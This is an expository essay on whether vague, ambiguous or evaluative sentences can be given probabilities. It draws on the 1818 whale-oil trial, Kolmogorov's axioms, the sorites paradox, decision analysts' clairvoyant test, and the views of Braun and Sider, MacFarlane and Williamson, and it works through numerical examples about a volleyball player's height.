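# When a scientific claim is too vague or too value-laden to have a probability

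## What a probability requires of a sentence

Probability theory assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely it is to be true. A proposition is definitely true or definitely false in every possible state of the world. But scientists, forecasters and gamblers ask for the probabilities of sentences, many of which contain words such as "most", "safe" or "measurement" that leave open what would make the sentence true. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether such a sentence can have a probability and, if so, what the number would mean.

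A New York trial of December 1818 depended on the meaning of one such word. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) describes it as a dispute over whether whale oil is a form of fish oil. James Maurice, an inspector of fish oil, sought $75 from Samuel Judd over three casks of whale oil. The Legislature had ordered the inspection of all fish oil sold in New York to protect the public from contaminated oil, and the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* gives the penalty for evading inspection as $25 a barrel. Accounts disagree about Judd's trade. The Society says he bought the oil, List and colleagues call him a fisherman, and a newspaper report of 1 January 1819, reprinted in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), says he sold it.

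Nobody disputed that the casks held whale oil. Maurice's lawyers argued that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil, and they cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and a former senator, testified for Judd that a whale was "no more a fish than a man". The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Before the verdict, a spectator could have put a probability on the jury finding for Maurice, since it would either do so or not. But the probability that whale oil is fish oil is 0 if "fish" has Mitchill's meaning and 1 if it has Maurice's, and learning more about whales would not help her choose between the two meanings.

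### Sentences, propositions and events

A sentence is a string of words, and a proposition is what a speaker may express with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that people can jointly believe or doubt and that are, in the first instance, true or false. In one of its examples, Smith looks out of a window in London and comes to believe that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, wakes up thinking the same words because of yesterday's weather report, and then sees sunshine. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they believe different propositions, although the same sentence could express both. Conversely, an English sentence and its Spanish translation can express the same proposition.

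In everyday speech, an event is something that happens at a place and time, like the shower over London. A shower may or may not happen, but it isn't the kind of thing that can be true or false. Mathematicians use "event" to mean a set of possible outcomes, and they assign probabilities to these sets.

The standard axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, make this plain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out as follows. Let Ω be the set of all possible states, and let F be a collection of subsets of Ω that contains Ω itself and is closed under complement and union. A probability function P gives each set in F a number, such that:

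- P(A) ≥ 0 for every A in F;
- P(Ω) = 1;
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no member in common.

For one throw of a fair die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and the set of even results {2, 4, 6} has probability 3/6. None of this mentions sentences. To give a sentence S a number, one must first find the set of states in which S is true, written

[S] = {ω in Ω : S is true in ω},

and then take P([S]). "The die lands on an even number" picks out {2, 4, 6}. "The die lands on a high number" clearly includes 6 and clearly excludes 1, but what about 4? With {4, 5, 6} the probability is 1/2, with {5, 6} it is 1/3, and until someone chooses there is no set for P to act on.

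Negation further requires S to be either true or false in every state. The sentence "not S" is true in exactly the states outside [S], so the axioms yield P(S) + P(not S) = 1, which leaves no probability for states in which S is neither true nor false.

The same encyclopedia article gives an alternative set of axioms that assigns probabilities directly to sentences in a formal language. One axiom gives probability 1 to every truth of classical logic, including "S or not S". Since S and "not S" are incompatible, their probabilities again add up to 1. An English sentence still has to be translated into something that is either true or false before these axioms apply to it.

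In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist Jaynes imagines a robot that reasons by probability and, "for the time being", considers only propositions that have an unambiguous meaning and are either true or false. Nobody needs to be able to find out which, and Jaynes remarks that people usually consult the robot because they can't. His example is "Beethoven and Berlioz never met". The two composers' lives overlapped by 24 years, but Berlioz's memoirs do not mention a meeting, so Jaynes doubts there was one. Probably nobody can settle the question now, but the robot may still reason about it. Decision analysts apply the same requirement with the clairvoyant test, which a question passes if someone who knew every physical fact could answer it without asking what it meant.

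Jaynes believes both that Beethoven and Berlioz never met and that Beethoven's music has "a better sustained quality" than that of Berlioz. His reasoning robot may consider only the first, though he hopes that a later extension of the theory will include the second. The difference is a little less sharp than he suggests, because "met" has doubtful cases too, such as a nod across a concert hall. But few people would give a silent nod between the two composers any real probability, so counting it as a meeting would hardly change the probability that they met. By contrast, the probability that Beethoven's music has the better sustained quality depends almost entirely on what that phrase means.

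### Ambiguity, missing parameters and missing standards

A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. List and colleagues classify the whale case as ambiguity. A scientific example is "The drug had a significant effect", where "significant" may mean that the effect was large enough to matter to patients or only that the data passed a statistical test. An everyday example is "There is a bat in the garage".

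A listener can assign probabilities to the meanings a speaker might have intended. Suppose a speaker says there is a bat in the garage, and the listener's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.9 that the garage holds a baseball bat and 0.01 that it holds the animal. If the listener thinks the two meanings equally likely and treats the speaker's choice of meaning as independent of what is in the garage, the probability that the speaker expressed something true is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455. This is a probability about the speaker, not the listener's credence that the garage holds either kind of bat. In the whale case, the presiding judge, Recorder Richard Riker, used evidence about intended meaning. While Judd's request for a new trial was pending, the Legislature passed a new act limiting inspection to fish liver oil. Riker inferred that the old act had covered whale oil and, as the Historical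 Society of the New York Courts reports, refused the request. The new act was evidence of what lawmakers had meant, not of whether whales are fish.

A sentence has a missing parameter when it does not state something it needs in order to be true or false, such as a place, a purpose or a comparison group. "It is raining" lacks a place. "The two flashes happened at the same time" lacks a frame of reference if the flashes are far apart. *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein, 1905) points out that a clock at A times only events near A, and a clock at B only events near B, so a common time for both places needs a definition. The paper defines one by stipulating that light takes as long to go from A to B as from B to A. Observers in relative motion who all follow this rule disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. The sentence about the flashes therefore has no truth-value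 until someone names a frame of reference, however accurate the clocks are.

Gaps like this are easy to overlook. Jaynes offers "The refractive index of water is less than 1.3" as a proposition so plain that it stirs no emotion. It is false for visible light, where the index is about 1.33, but true for infrared light with a wavelength near 2.8 micrometres. Physicists normally assume visible light, so the sentence seems complete without a stated wavelength.

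Philosophers of language dispute what a speaker has expressed when the parameter is absent. Bach (2007), in *The excluded middle*, rejects as dogma the view that every declarative sentence without words like "I" or "here" expresses a proposition, and holds that some express only a fragment of one. Schoubye and Stokke, in *What is Said?*, reply that stock examples such as "Tipper is ready" and "Steel is strong enough" only seem incomplete, and that the question under discussion in a conversation explains how they acquire fuller meanings. The dispute matters less for probability than for grammar, because on either account, someone who wants the probability of what an engineer meant by "Steel is strong enough" has to learn from the conversation what the steel is for.

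Evaluative terms, words that praise, condemn or recommend, need a standard, and speakers often leave it out. Suppose every expert accepts that a vaccine causes one serious reaction per million doses. One doctor compares that with the harm of the disease and says "The vaccine is safe". Another agrees on every medical fact but thinks a product for healthy children should cause no serious reactions at all. "She is a good tennis player" has the same problem. Égré (2026) observes in *Vagueness* that "good" in a sport leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them against each other. List and colleagues give a moral example, in which different criteria of right and wrong yield different verdicts on a dilemma. There is also a dispute about whether such sentences state facts at all.

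A claim can have a probability even if people feel strongly about it. Jaynes notes that people judge a proposition along several dimensions at once, as plausible, desirable, amusing or morally right, while his hypothetical reasoning robot tracks only plausibility. "Your mother-in-law just wrecked your new car" is highly unwelcome news, but it can still have a probability. Assigning a probability becomes a problem when the speaker is asserting the praise or blame itself.

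### Vagueness and the heap

A word is vague when it has no agreed sharp boundary, so that some cases neither clearly fall under it nor clearly fall outside it. "Tall" is an everyday example and "obese" a medical one. Égré describes "tall" as meaning "whose height exceeds t", with t left open, and therefore counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the exact readings lie close together. "Taller than 185 cm" is close in meaning to "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity because a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning he intended. He can explain that by "child" he meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but he cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen merely by intending it. This report also keeps them separate, because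 asking the speaker can resolve an ambiguous sentence but does little to make a vague one precise.

A broad claim need not be vague. Égré's example, "two or four or six", leaves a hearer uncertain about the number but has exact truth conditions. "Between 180 and 200 cm" is also broad but exact, so P can assign it a probability directly.

A borderline case is one in which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and some cases are borderline only because the evidence is poor. In the encyclopedia's example, a boy looks as if he might be obese. His mother computes his body mass index, his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres, and compares it with a limit of 30. If the result is close, she can consult a weight-for-height chart, and then consider his muscle and bone. Each test may decide a case that the previous one left open. If no possible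 inquiry would settle the question, the boy is an absolute borderline case, and the doubt comes from the concept of obesity. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that such uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Nobody can find out whether Beethoven met Berlioz either, but that is because a fact about the two men is missing.

The heap paradox, or sorites, shows how a word without a sharp boundary can lead to absurd conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain is too small a change to make the difference, so two grains do not make a heap, and neither do three. After 999,999 such steps, this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not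 make a heap. The argument also works backwards, so that if a million grains make a heap, a single grain does too. It requires only an ordered series, neighbours that differ very slightly, and a word that is true at one end and false at the other, so "tall", "old" and "bald" work as well as "heap".

The paradox matters for probability because an ordinary probability is given to a set of outcomes. Let Ω be the numbers of grains from 1 to 1,000,000, and suppose that "That is a heap" picks out a set of them that contains 1,000,000 but not 1. That set has a smallest member, k, so k − 1 grains are not a heap and adding one grain makes them a heap. Giving "That is a heap" an ordinary probability therefore means accepting an exact line between one grain and a million, whether or not anyone can say where it is.

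Quantity words also lack a sharp boundary, and they depend on a group that the sentence may not specify. Égré contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which one can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain unclear after the count. This is partly because five siblings may be many in one country or century and few in another. Even within one comparison group, no particular number is where "many" begins. "Most patients improved" has the same two defects. Suppose 100 patients enter a trial, 70 complete it, and 40 improve, all of them among those who completed. That is 40 per cent of those who entered and 57 per cent of those who finished, and the sentence does not specify which group it concerns. Once the group is settled, a reader may still wonder whether 57 per cent is enough for "most".

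### Anna's height

"Tall" also needs a comparison group, but the word remains vague even when the group is fixed. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on vagueness. The example here fixes the comparison group to isolate this vagueness. Anna plays in a volleyball league, and the question is whether she is tall for a player there.

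Suppose a player in the league has never been measured, and her height is equally likely to be anything from 180 to 200 cm. Each one-centimetre interval in that range then has a probability of 1/20, so any exact claim about her height has a probability. For example, the probability that she is over 188 cm is 12/20, or 0.6. Competent speakers in the league accept different cut-offs for "tall", from 185 to 195 cm. She is tall by all of these cut-offs if her height is above 195 cm, by none if it is below 185 cm, and a borderline case if it is in between.

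The example is simplified in two ways. It gives the band sharp ends, but in real speech these would be blurred too, since people are no clearer about where borderline tallness starts than about where tallness does. It also puts a probability on Anna's height but not on the cut-offs. It lists the cut-offs speakers accept, without assuming that one is correct or that some are likelier than others.

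Measuring Anna would remove all doubt about her height, but if she turned out to be 190 cm, the speaker with a cut-off of 186 cm would still call her tall and the speaker with a cut-off of 194 cm would still deny it. Before anyone measures her, the facts of the example determine the probability that she exceeds any given cut-off, but not which cut-off to use, so they don't give a single probability that she is tall.

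## The strict view that a sentence must be exact before it has a probability

Nothing in the example of Anna's height sets a cut-off for "tall". On one long-standing view, "Anna is tall" therefore has no probability until someone makes it exact, because it does not yet make a claim that could be likely or unlikely. In the 1890s, the German logician Gottlob Frege made the same demand for exactness in logic.

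Frege wrote to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in September 1896 that logic "can only recognize sharply delimited concepts" (discussed in John MacFarlane's lectures *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, 2020). He held that a predicate, a phrase such as "is bald" that applies to some things and not to others, has a meaning fit for logic only if its definition settles whether it applies to every object. If a mathematician defines a function for whole numbers but not for fractions, its symbol lacks such a meaning. On this view, logic does not apply to a vague predicate even in clear cases. It does not apply to the argument "Telly Savalas was a bald actor; therefore he was bald", for example, although Savalas was clearly bald.

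Frege blamed the heap paradox on people who treat "heap" as if it had a sharp boundary, and he compared them to geometers who mistake threads for lines and knots for points. He accepted vagueness in everyday language, which he thought works if speaker and hearer attach roughly the same thought to a sentence. But he held that a word that occurs twice in a proof must mean exactly the same thing both times.

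A probability calculation, like a proof, requires each word to keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose a scout uses a cut-off of 185 cm to judge whether Anna is tall and 195 cm to judge whether she is not tall. Her height is equally likely to be anything from 180 to 200 cm, so the scout gets 0.75 for "tall" and 0.75 for "not tall". These add up to 1.5, although the axioms require 1. The scout has made no mistake about Anna's height, and the error comes from changing the cut-off.

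MacFarlane points out that the vocabularies of economics, psychology and biology do not meet Frege's standard, and arguably those of chemistry and physics do not either, yet logic is plainly useful in all these sciences. A defender of the standard has to explain why logic works so well with sentences that fail it.

### Clouds of propositions

Braun and Sider (2007) give the most developed explanation in *Vague, So Untrue*. They call their position semantic nihilism, the view that almost no English sentence is strictly true or false.

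Braun and Sider assume that properties and propositions are exact. "Tall" could stand for the property of exceeding 185 cm, or of exceeding 186 cm, and so on, and any person definitely has or lacks each of these properties. Something would have to select one of them as the meaning of "tall". Braun and Sider consider how people use a word, how natural the candidate properties are, and what causal links connect speakers with those properties, and they conclude that these facts together still leave many equally good candidates. "Anna is tall" therefore does not single out one proposition.

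The ambiguous sentence "There is a bat in the garage" is neither true nor false until someone picks a meaning for "bat". Braun and Sider apply the same rule to vague sentences. They hold that a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false, and that a vague sentence is neither because it has no unique meaning.

Most philosophers who accept truth-value gaps confine them to borderline cases. Braun and Sider extend them to clear cases, because they think a vague word lacks a unique meaning whatever it describes. On their view, neither "A man with no hairs on his head is bald" nor "Snow is white" is true. Even "If five piled stones are a heap then five piled stones are a heap" lacks a truth-value.

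Braun and Sider defend ordinary talk by associating each vague sentence with a "cloud" of propositions, one for each legitimate way of making it exact, or sharpening. They call a sentence approximately true when every proposition in its cloud is true, and approximately false when every one is false. If Anna is 198 cm tall, "Anna is tall" is approximately true, since she exceeds every cut-off from 185 to 195. At 182 cm it is approximately false, and at 190 cm it is neither. A sentence can be nearly right without being approximately true in this sense. If a jar holds 256,292 pennies, "The jar holds 256,291 pennies" is very close but not approximately true.

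This theory implies that speakers almost never tell the truth, although they are supposed to. Braun and Sider reply that insisting on strict truth would be "pointlessly fussy", since the differences between the propositions in a cloud seldom matter. People ignore the vagueness and treat an approximately true sentence as true. They stop ignoring it in borderline cases, where they will assert neither that five piled stones are a heap nor that they are not.

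One attraction of the theory is its treatment of the heap paradox. Asked where the heap begins, someone who has never studied philosophy will probably say that it depends on what you mean by "heap". Braun and Sider agree. If "heap" means a pile of at least 40 stones throughout the argument, the step from 39 to 40 is false. If it means at least 41, the step from 40 to 41 is false. If its meaning shifts, every step may be true, but the argument is no longer valid. No special logic is needed, because any argument valid in ordinary logic leads from approximately true premises to an approximately true conclusion, provided each word keeps the same sharpening throughout.

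One objection is that the theory refutes itself. Its statement contains vague terms, such as "legitimate", so by its own standard it is untrue. Braun and Sider accept that it is untrue, and add that every sentence in their paper is too. They claim only that the sentences are approximately true, which is as much as any successful inquirer achieves. They imagine God choosing exact meanings for "refer" and "express" and then stating a version of the theory that is strictly true. Whether or not this image is persuasive, their reply is consistent, because the objection needs the extra premise that nobody should accept an untrue sentence, and they deny that premise.

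They give a similar answer about the cloud's blurred edges. "Legitimate sharpening" is itself vague, so a statement about where the edges lie is also at best approximately true.

Braun and Sider discuss only truth, but their view extends easily to probability. Each sharpening of "Anna is tall" picks out a set of possible states, and that set has a probability. The probability is 15/20, or 0.75, with a cut-off of 185 cm, 0.5 with 190 cm, and 0.25 with 195 cm. The sentence itself picks out no set, so the question "How probable is it that Anna is tall?" has no answer until someone fixes the cut-off.

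Taken strictly, this reasoning also denies a probability to "Snow is white". But every reasonable sharpening of that sentence has a probability very close to 1, so we can safely ignore the vagueness and speak as if the sentence itself had a probability. Sometimes the sharpenings agree exactly. MacFarlane describes a man who is either 180 cm or 200 cm tall, with equal probability, when the cut-off for "tall" lies somewhere between 185 and 195 cm. He is tall with probability 0.5 wherever in that range the cut-off falls. Anna's case is different, because the choice of cut-off can triple the probability or cut it to a third.

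### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts reached a similar rule for practical reasons. Decision analysis, which the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s, is a method of making choices under uncertainty. Its practitioners interview experts, turn their judgements into probabilities and feed these into a model of the decision. Analysts usually credit Howard with the clairvoyant test, or clarity test. Its purpose, according to his *Decision Analysis* (1988), is to make sure that "we know what we are talking about".

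*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes an early version of the clairvoyant test. Before an interview, the analyst considers whether a clairvoyant could give the value of the uncertain quantity as a single number without asking for clarification. The "price of wheat in 1974" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the buying or selling price. The paper replaces it with the closing price of durum wheat on 30 June 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. The paper was presented at a conference in 1972 and later reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

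Spetzler and Staël von Holstein regard probability as personal, a record of what somebody knows, and they expect two people to give different numbers for the same quantity. The rule therefore does not come from distrust of opinion. It ensures that both people are judging the same quantity. Suppose two scouts both spread their probability for Anna's height evenly from 180 to 200 cm, but one says that she is tall with probability 0.75 and the other says 0.25. They appear to disagree sharply, but they differ only in what they mean by "tall", and no new evidence about Anna would explain the gap. A club manager who averaged their answers would get 0.5, which is neither scout's probability that she is tall. If the manager instead asked for the probability that she is taller than 190 cm, both would say 0.5. Scouts who gave different answers to that question would be disagreeing about her height.

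"Anna is tall" fails the test. A clairvoyant who knew her height to the millimetre and every past use of the word in the league would still have to ask how tall counts as tall, unless usage fixes a hidden cut-off, as some philosophers hold. "Anna is over 190 cm" does much better but is still not exact, because people lose about a centimetre of height between morning and evening, and in this example a centimetre changes the probability by 0.05. A careful question-writer would add "barefoot, at the medical on the first morning of the season".

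On the strict view, "Wheat will be expensive this summer" is too vague to have a probability. It needs a price above which wheat counts as expensive, as well as everything on the 1972 list. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened the question *What will be the closing price of wheat in the US* (2022) on 25 February, as war in Ukraine threatened supplies. The organisers set the date as 15 June, chose the broadcaster CNBC's figures to decide the outcome, and noted that the market prices wheat in lots of 5,000 bushels. Forecasting questions usually specify these four things: a quantity, a date, a deciding source and a unit.

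Even so, on 15 March the organisers had to add a note that CNBC's label "USD" was not technically accurate, and they removed the dollar signs. Traders quote these contracts in cents per bushel, so a figure of 1,000 means ten dollars a bushel. The 1972 example also had a problem with units. The quantity of wheat comes first on Spetzler and Staël von Holstein's list of what the clairvoyant needs to know, but their corrected version still omits it. A reader of either question could probably have guessed the unit, but prediction markets, where money depends on the answer, have had disputes over wording that looked complete.

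As Braun and Sider would expect, even "closing price" has doubtful cases, such as a day when the exchange halts trading early, so the clairvoyant test cannot require a sentence with no possible doubtful case. In practice, a question passes when its doubtful cases are so improbable that settling them either way would hardly change the probability. On that reading, the test is much the same as the notion of ignoring vagueness. Under either, a person can speak of the probability of a slightly vague sentence but not of "Anna is tall". Rewriting a sentence to pass the test usually changes what it says, a drawback shared by explication, which replaces an inexact concept with an exact one.

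### The man who might be 193 cm tall

The main objection to clouds concerns what people learn from vague remarks. MacFarlane imagines a group of people who have all seen Richard but are unsure of his height, which could be anything from 190 to 195 cm. In their conversation, the acceptable cut-offs for "tall" run from 185 to 195 cm. Someone says "Richard is tall", and the others accept it.

If Braun and Sider are right, the remark is proper only when every proposition in the cloud is true. The most demanding one puts the cut-off at 195 cm. Since nobody thinks Richard could be taller than that, the group should conclude from the remark that he is 195 cm. If they later learned that he is 193 cm, they would have to take back "Richard is tall" as false, just as they would have to take back "Richard is 195 cm tall". But they would actually say that Richard is tall, as they thought, and stop using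 any cut-off above 193 cm.

Suppose Richard's height is equally likely to fall anywhere between 190 and 195 cm. The probability that he exceeds the cut-off is 1 for any cut-off up to 190 cm, 0.6 for 192, 0.2 for 194 and 0 for 195. The probability that he exceeds them all is therefore 0. By the standard of approximate truth, a remark that everyone present accepts without objection would be practically certain to fail.

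Braun and Sider could appeal to a mechanism that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1979. When a remark would be unacceptable under the current assumptions of a conversation, listeners quietly adjust those assumptions. If someone says that France is hexagonal, for example, the others relax their standard for "hexagonal" instead of objecting that the borders are crooked. Similarly, listeners might lower the highest cut-off for "tall" so that Richard passes. MacFarlane agrees that this works when everyone knows Richard's height. In the example, however, they don't know it, and the remark could be approximately true without any adjustment because Richard might be 195 cm, so listeners have no need to make one.

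A defender can say that listeners also adjust the limit for "tall" when the speaker would otherwise have no grounds for the remark, and nobody here thinks the speaker knows that Richard is 195 cm. MacFarlane doubts that listeners could agree on a new limit, since it would depend on exactly how much evidence the speaker has. A second objection seems stronger. Even if the speaker had excellent evidence that Richard was 195 cm, a later measurement of 193 cm would not oblige anyone to withdraw the word "tall".

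Other sentences raise the same problem. MacFarlane considers the claim that either "tall" applies to everybody above 193 cm or Richard's height is at most 193 cm. Accepting this rules out the combination of a height for Richard and a cut-off for "tall" that are both above 193 cm, but it need not rule out any height or cut-off on its own. The rule that every sharpening must be true turns the sentence into a claim that Richard is at most 193 cm, because with a cut-off of 194 or 195 cm the sentence is true only if he is. A theory that keeps separate lists of possible heights and acceptable cut-offs cannot represent a link between them.

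Other philosophers have used clouds with weaker rules. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, for instance, let a speaker put forward a cloud of propositions when she is in a position to assert at least one of them. Under this rule "Richard is tall" would be easy to justify, but it becomes hard to say what the listeners have accepted. In *Seeing Through the Clouds* (MacFarlane), a woman sees a man of 190 cm and says "He's tall", and her listeners nod. Nothing in their minds or hers determines whether they have agreed that he is at least 185 cm, or 185.1, or 185.2, so the nod cannot have added any particular one of these propositions to what they all take for granted.

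### Vague assertions as plans

MacFarlane himself keeps a single content for each assertion but changes the kind of content. He adapts the work of Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher who held that a judgement such as "I ought to pack" expresses a plan as well as a belief. On this account, calling Richard tall is partly a statement about Richard and partly a proposal about how to use the word "tall".

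The formal version uses pairs. Let w be a possible state of the world and h a "hyperplan", an imaginary plan so complete that it settles every choice, including where to draw the line for "tall". The content of "Richard is tall" is the set

{(w, h) : Richard's height in w ≥ the cut-off for "tall" in h}.

Accepting the sentence means discarding every pair outside this set, and the effect depends on what the group already takes for granted. If they know that Richard is 189 cm tall, the sentence amounts to a proposal to put the cut-off no higher than 189 cm. If they have already agreed on a cut-off of 189 cm, they learn that he is at least that tall. If they have settled neither his height nor the cut-off, whatever they later learn about one will limit the other. If Richard then turns out to be 193 cm tall, no one has to retract anything.

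MacFarlane supports this with evidence from how sentences sound. Suppose we know Miguel's exact height and he is a borderline case of a tall man. "Miguel is probably tall" sounds wrong, because it suggests that we are unsure of his height, whereas "We should probably count Miguel as tall" sounds fine. The pattern reverses when we compare him with a pole whose length we can only estimate. "Miguel is probably taller than that pole" is natural, and "We should probably count Miguel as taller than that pole" is strange. MacFarlane concludes that people judging a borderline case are undecided, not ignorant. The contrast is real, but it rests on one philosopher's judgment and not on a survey of speakers.

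The plan view gives nearly the same result for probability as the strict view. Once a plan fixes the cut-off at t centimetres, the probability that Anna is tall is the probability that her height exceeds t, which is (200 − t)/20 for cut-offs between 180 and 200. While the cut-off is undecided, there is at best a range of probabilities, from 0.25 to 0.75, and MacFarlane sees no way to reduce it to one number.

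MacFarlane argues that the probability of a future decision about the cut-off for "tall" is not the probability that someone is tall now. Even if the league is 80 per cent likely to settle on a cut-off below Anna's measured height, it does not follow that she is 80 per cent likely to be tall. MacFarlane compares this with the case of Mary, who loves farming and the arts and has to devote her life to one of them. She prefers the country if she farms and the city if she chooses the arts, and she thinks it 80 per cent likely that she will choose the arts. That does not make her 80 per cent likely to prefer the city now, because she has no settled preference yet. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein have a parallel rule in decision analysis, that experts should be asked for probabilities only of quantities the decision-maker does not control. If people choose the cut-off, it is not such a quantity.

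### What Braun and Sider can answer

Braun and Sider wrote thirteen years before MacFarlane's lectures and do not discuss the case of Richard, but their theory leaves room for some replies. They give a standard for when a remark is good enough to make, but say little about what listeners should add to their beliefs. MacFarlane adds the step from what speakers may say to what listeners should believe. Braun and Sider could keep their standard and reject that step, but they would then need to explain what people learn from "Richard is tall".

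They could also insist that the remark is improper in this case. With cut-offs running up to 195 cm, a man of 193 cm is borderline, and they already hold that speakers avoid unqualified statements about borderline cases. A cautious speaker would say that Richard is "tallish" or "over 190". This reply is coherent, but people do call men of uncertain height tall, and few would think they had been wrong if the man turned out to be 193 cm.

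A better answer uses their remark that the range of legitimate sharpenings may vary with the context. Someone who calls Richard tall while knowing only that he is between 190 and 195 cm may already be speaking in a context where no cut-off above 190 is legitimate. The sentence is then approximately true, and it remains so when Richard turns out to be 193. This reply doesn't explain the either-or sentence, which connects heights and cut-offs without changing the range of either. MacFarlane's account has a clear advantage there.

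However, this objection does not show that "Anna is tall" has a probability. It concerns how a vague remark changes what people take for granted, and someone can accept it and still hold that the sentence has no probability until a cut-off is chosen. Braun and Sider hold this, and so does MacFarlane, but for different reasons. Braun and Sider think the sentence fails to single out one proposition, while MacFarlane thinks it has a single content that is partly about a decision nobody has yet made.

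## The view that a vague sentence has an unknown exact meaning

Braun, Sider and MacFarlane assume that nothing has yet settled where "tall" begins. If the cut-off is settled but unknown, "Anna is tall" is already true or false, and doubt about the cut-off can enter a probability in the same way as doubt about her height. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the way people use "tall" gives it a sharp boundary that nobody can know. The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, and later the builders of Bayesian models of language, make the smaller claim that a listener is unsure what a speaker means by "tall" and can become less unsure by listening.

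### Williamson's unknowable boundary

Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a summary of his 1994 book, holds that a vague sentence about a borderline case expresses a proposition that is true or false, and that "we cannot know which". On this view, if Anna turned out to be 190 cm tall, there would still be a fact about whether she is tall, but no measurement or survey of speakers would reveal it. Philosophers call this position epistemicism because it treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance.

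The argument for it starts from two principles about truth, which Dorr (2005) sets out in *Williamson on Epistemicism*. Applied to the remark that Anna is tall, they come to this:

- the remark is true if and only if Anna is tall;
- the remark is false if and only if Anna is not tall.

Suppose the remark is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that Anna is not tall. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that she is not tall. These contradict each other, so the remark must be true or false. But if Anna is a borderline case, nobody knows whether she is tall, so there is a truth about her that nobody knows.

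Dorr points out that the argument doesn't need the two principles about truth. Either Anna is tall or she is not, and we don't know which, so we are ignorant of something. Someone who rejects the principles still has to answer this shorter argument.

Classical logic also leads to a sharp boundary. In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane notes that a person with 50 million dollars is rich and a person with one dollar is not. By the rules of classical logic, it follows that somewhere between these two sums a single extra dollar makes a person rich. MacFarlane thinks this is a reason to expect some of those rules to fail for vague words, whereas Williamson accepts the conclusion.

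Braun and Sider can resist the argument earlier, because the two principles apply only to a remark that says some definite thing, and on their view "Anna is tall" does not single out one proposition. Williamson compares vague sentences with sentences that fail to say anything. There is no thirteenth planet, so it is odd to say "If the atmosphere were clearer, we would be able to see the thirteenth planet". But if the earth is a borderline case of being close to the sun, it still makes sense to say that the earth would be close to the sun if it orbited between Mercury and Venus. So "close to the sun" seems to have a meaning even when we apply it to a borderline case. Braun and Sider could reply that this remark about the earth is approximately true, which is enough for it to make sense.

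Williamson thinks that use, meaning the whole pattern of how people apply a word, fixes its boundary. Braun and Sider think that use leaves many equally good candidates. Williamson treats falsehood as the default in a tie, so if usage supports calling a player tall exactly as strongly as denying that she is tall, she is not tall. Dorr doubts that this rule can settle every tie. The name "Kilimanjaro" might relate equally well to two slightly different masses of rock, and mathematicians' use of *i* does not seem to favour one square root of −1 over the other. Defaulting to falsehood does not determine which of the two candidates either term refers to.

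Even if there is a boundary, Williamson has to explain why nobody can find it. He relies on the idea that knowledge requires a margin for error. According to his *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, a person knows something only if their situation is not too close to one in which the same belief would be mistaken. Someone who looks at a full stadium and guesses correctly that it holds 20,000 people doesn't know it, because they would have made the same guess if it held 19,990.

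A true statement that uses a vague word can fail to be knowledge because a slight difference in how people use the word could have made it false. Suppose that usage puts the cut-off for "tall" at 190.0 cm and Anna is 190.2 cm. A fan who calls her tall is right. But if people had used the word slightly differently, the cut-off might have been 190.3 cm, and the fan, not noticing the change, would have said the same words and been wrong. So the fan does not know that Anna is tall. If she is 198 cm, no small shift in usage would make the remark false, and the fan can know that she is tall.

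The explanation has to involve changes in language because some vague truths could not have been otherwise. Williamson's example is "17 is small", said of whole numbers. It is vague whether 17 is small, but 17 could not have been bigger or smaller than it is. However, speakers in some nearby situations use "small" a little more strictly.

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for the sake of argument that vague words have sharp cut-offs, but argue that Williamson's explanation of why we cannot know them is unsatisfactory. Dorr notes that this explanation seems to treat a belief as a silent assertion, whose words could have had a different meaning. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, reviews the best defences of sharp cut-offs and calls them "merely tours de force". Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic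 conception of vagueness*, answers that understanding what we say does not show us whether it is true. If only Williamson's explanation fails, sharp cut-offs may still exist, but he would have no account of why careful study of usage could not uncover them.

Williamson also argues from the behaviour of all-knowing speakers. In Dorr's simplified version, several cooperative, omniscient speakers look at a borderline pile, and each must say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all follow the instruction, either all of them say "yes" or none does, which suggests there is a right answer for them to know. Dorr objects that if it is indeterminate whether the pile is a heap, it is also indeterminate whether a speaker who says "yes" has followed the instruction, so nothing requires the speakers to respond alike. Whether "Anna is tall" passes the clairvoyant test depends on this dispute. If Williamson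 is right, a clairvoyant who knew exactly how usage fixes meaning could answer without asking how tall counts as tall.

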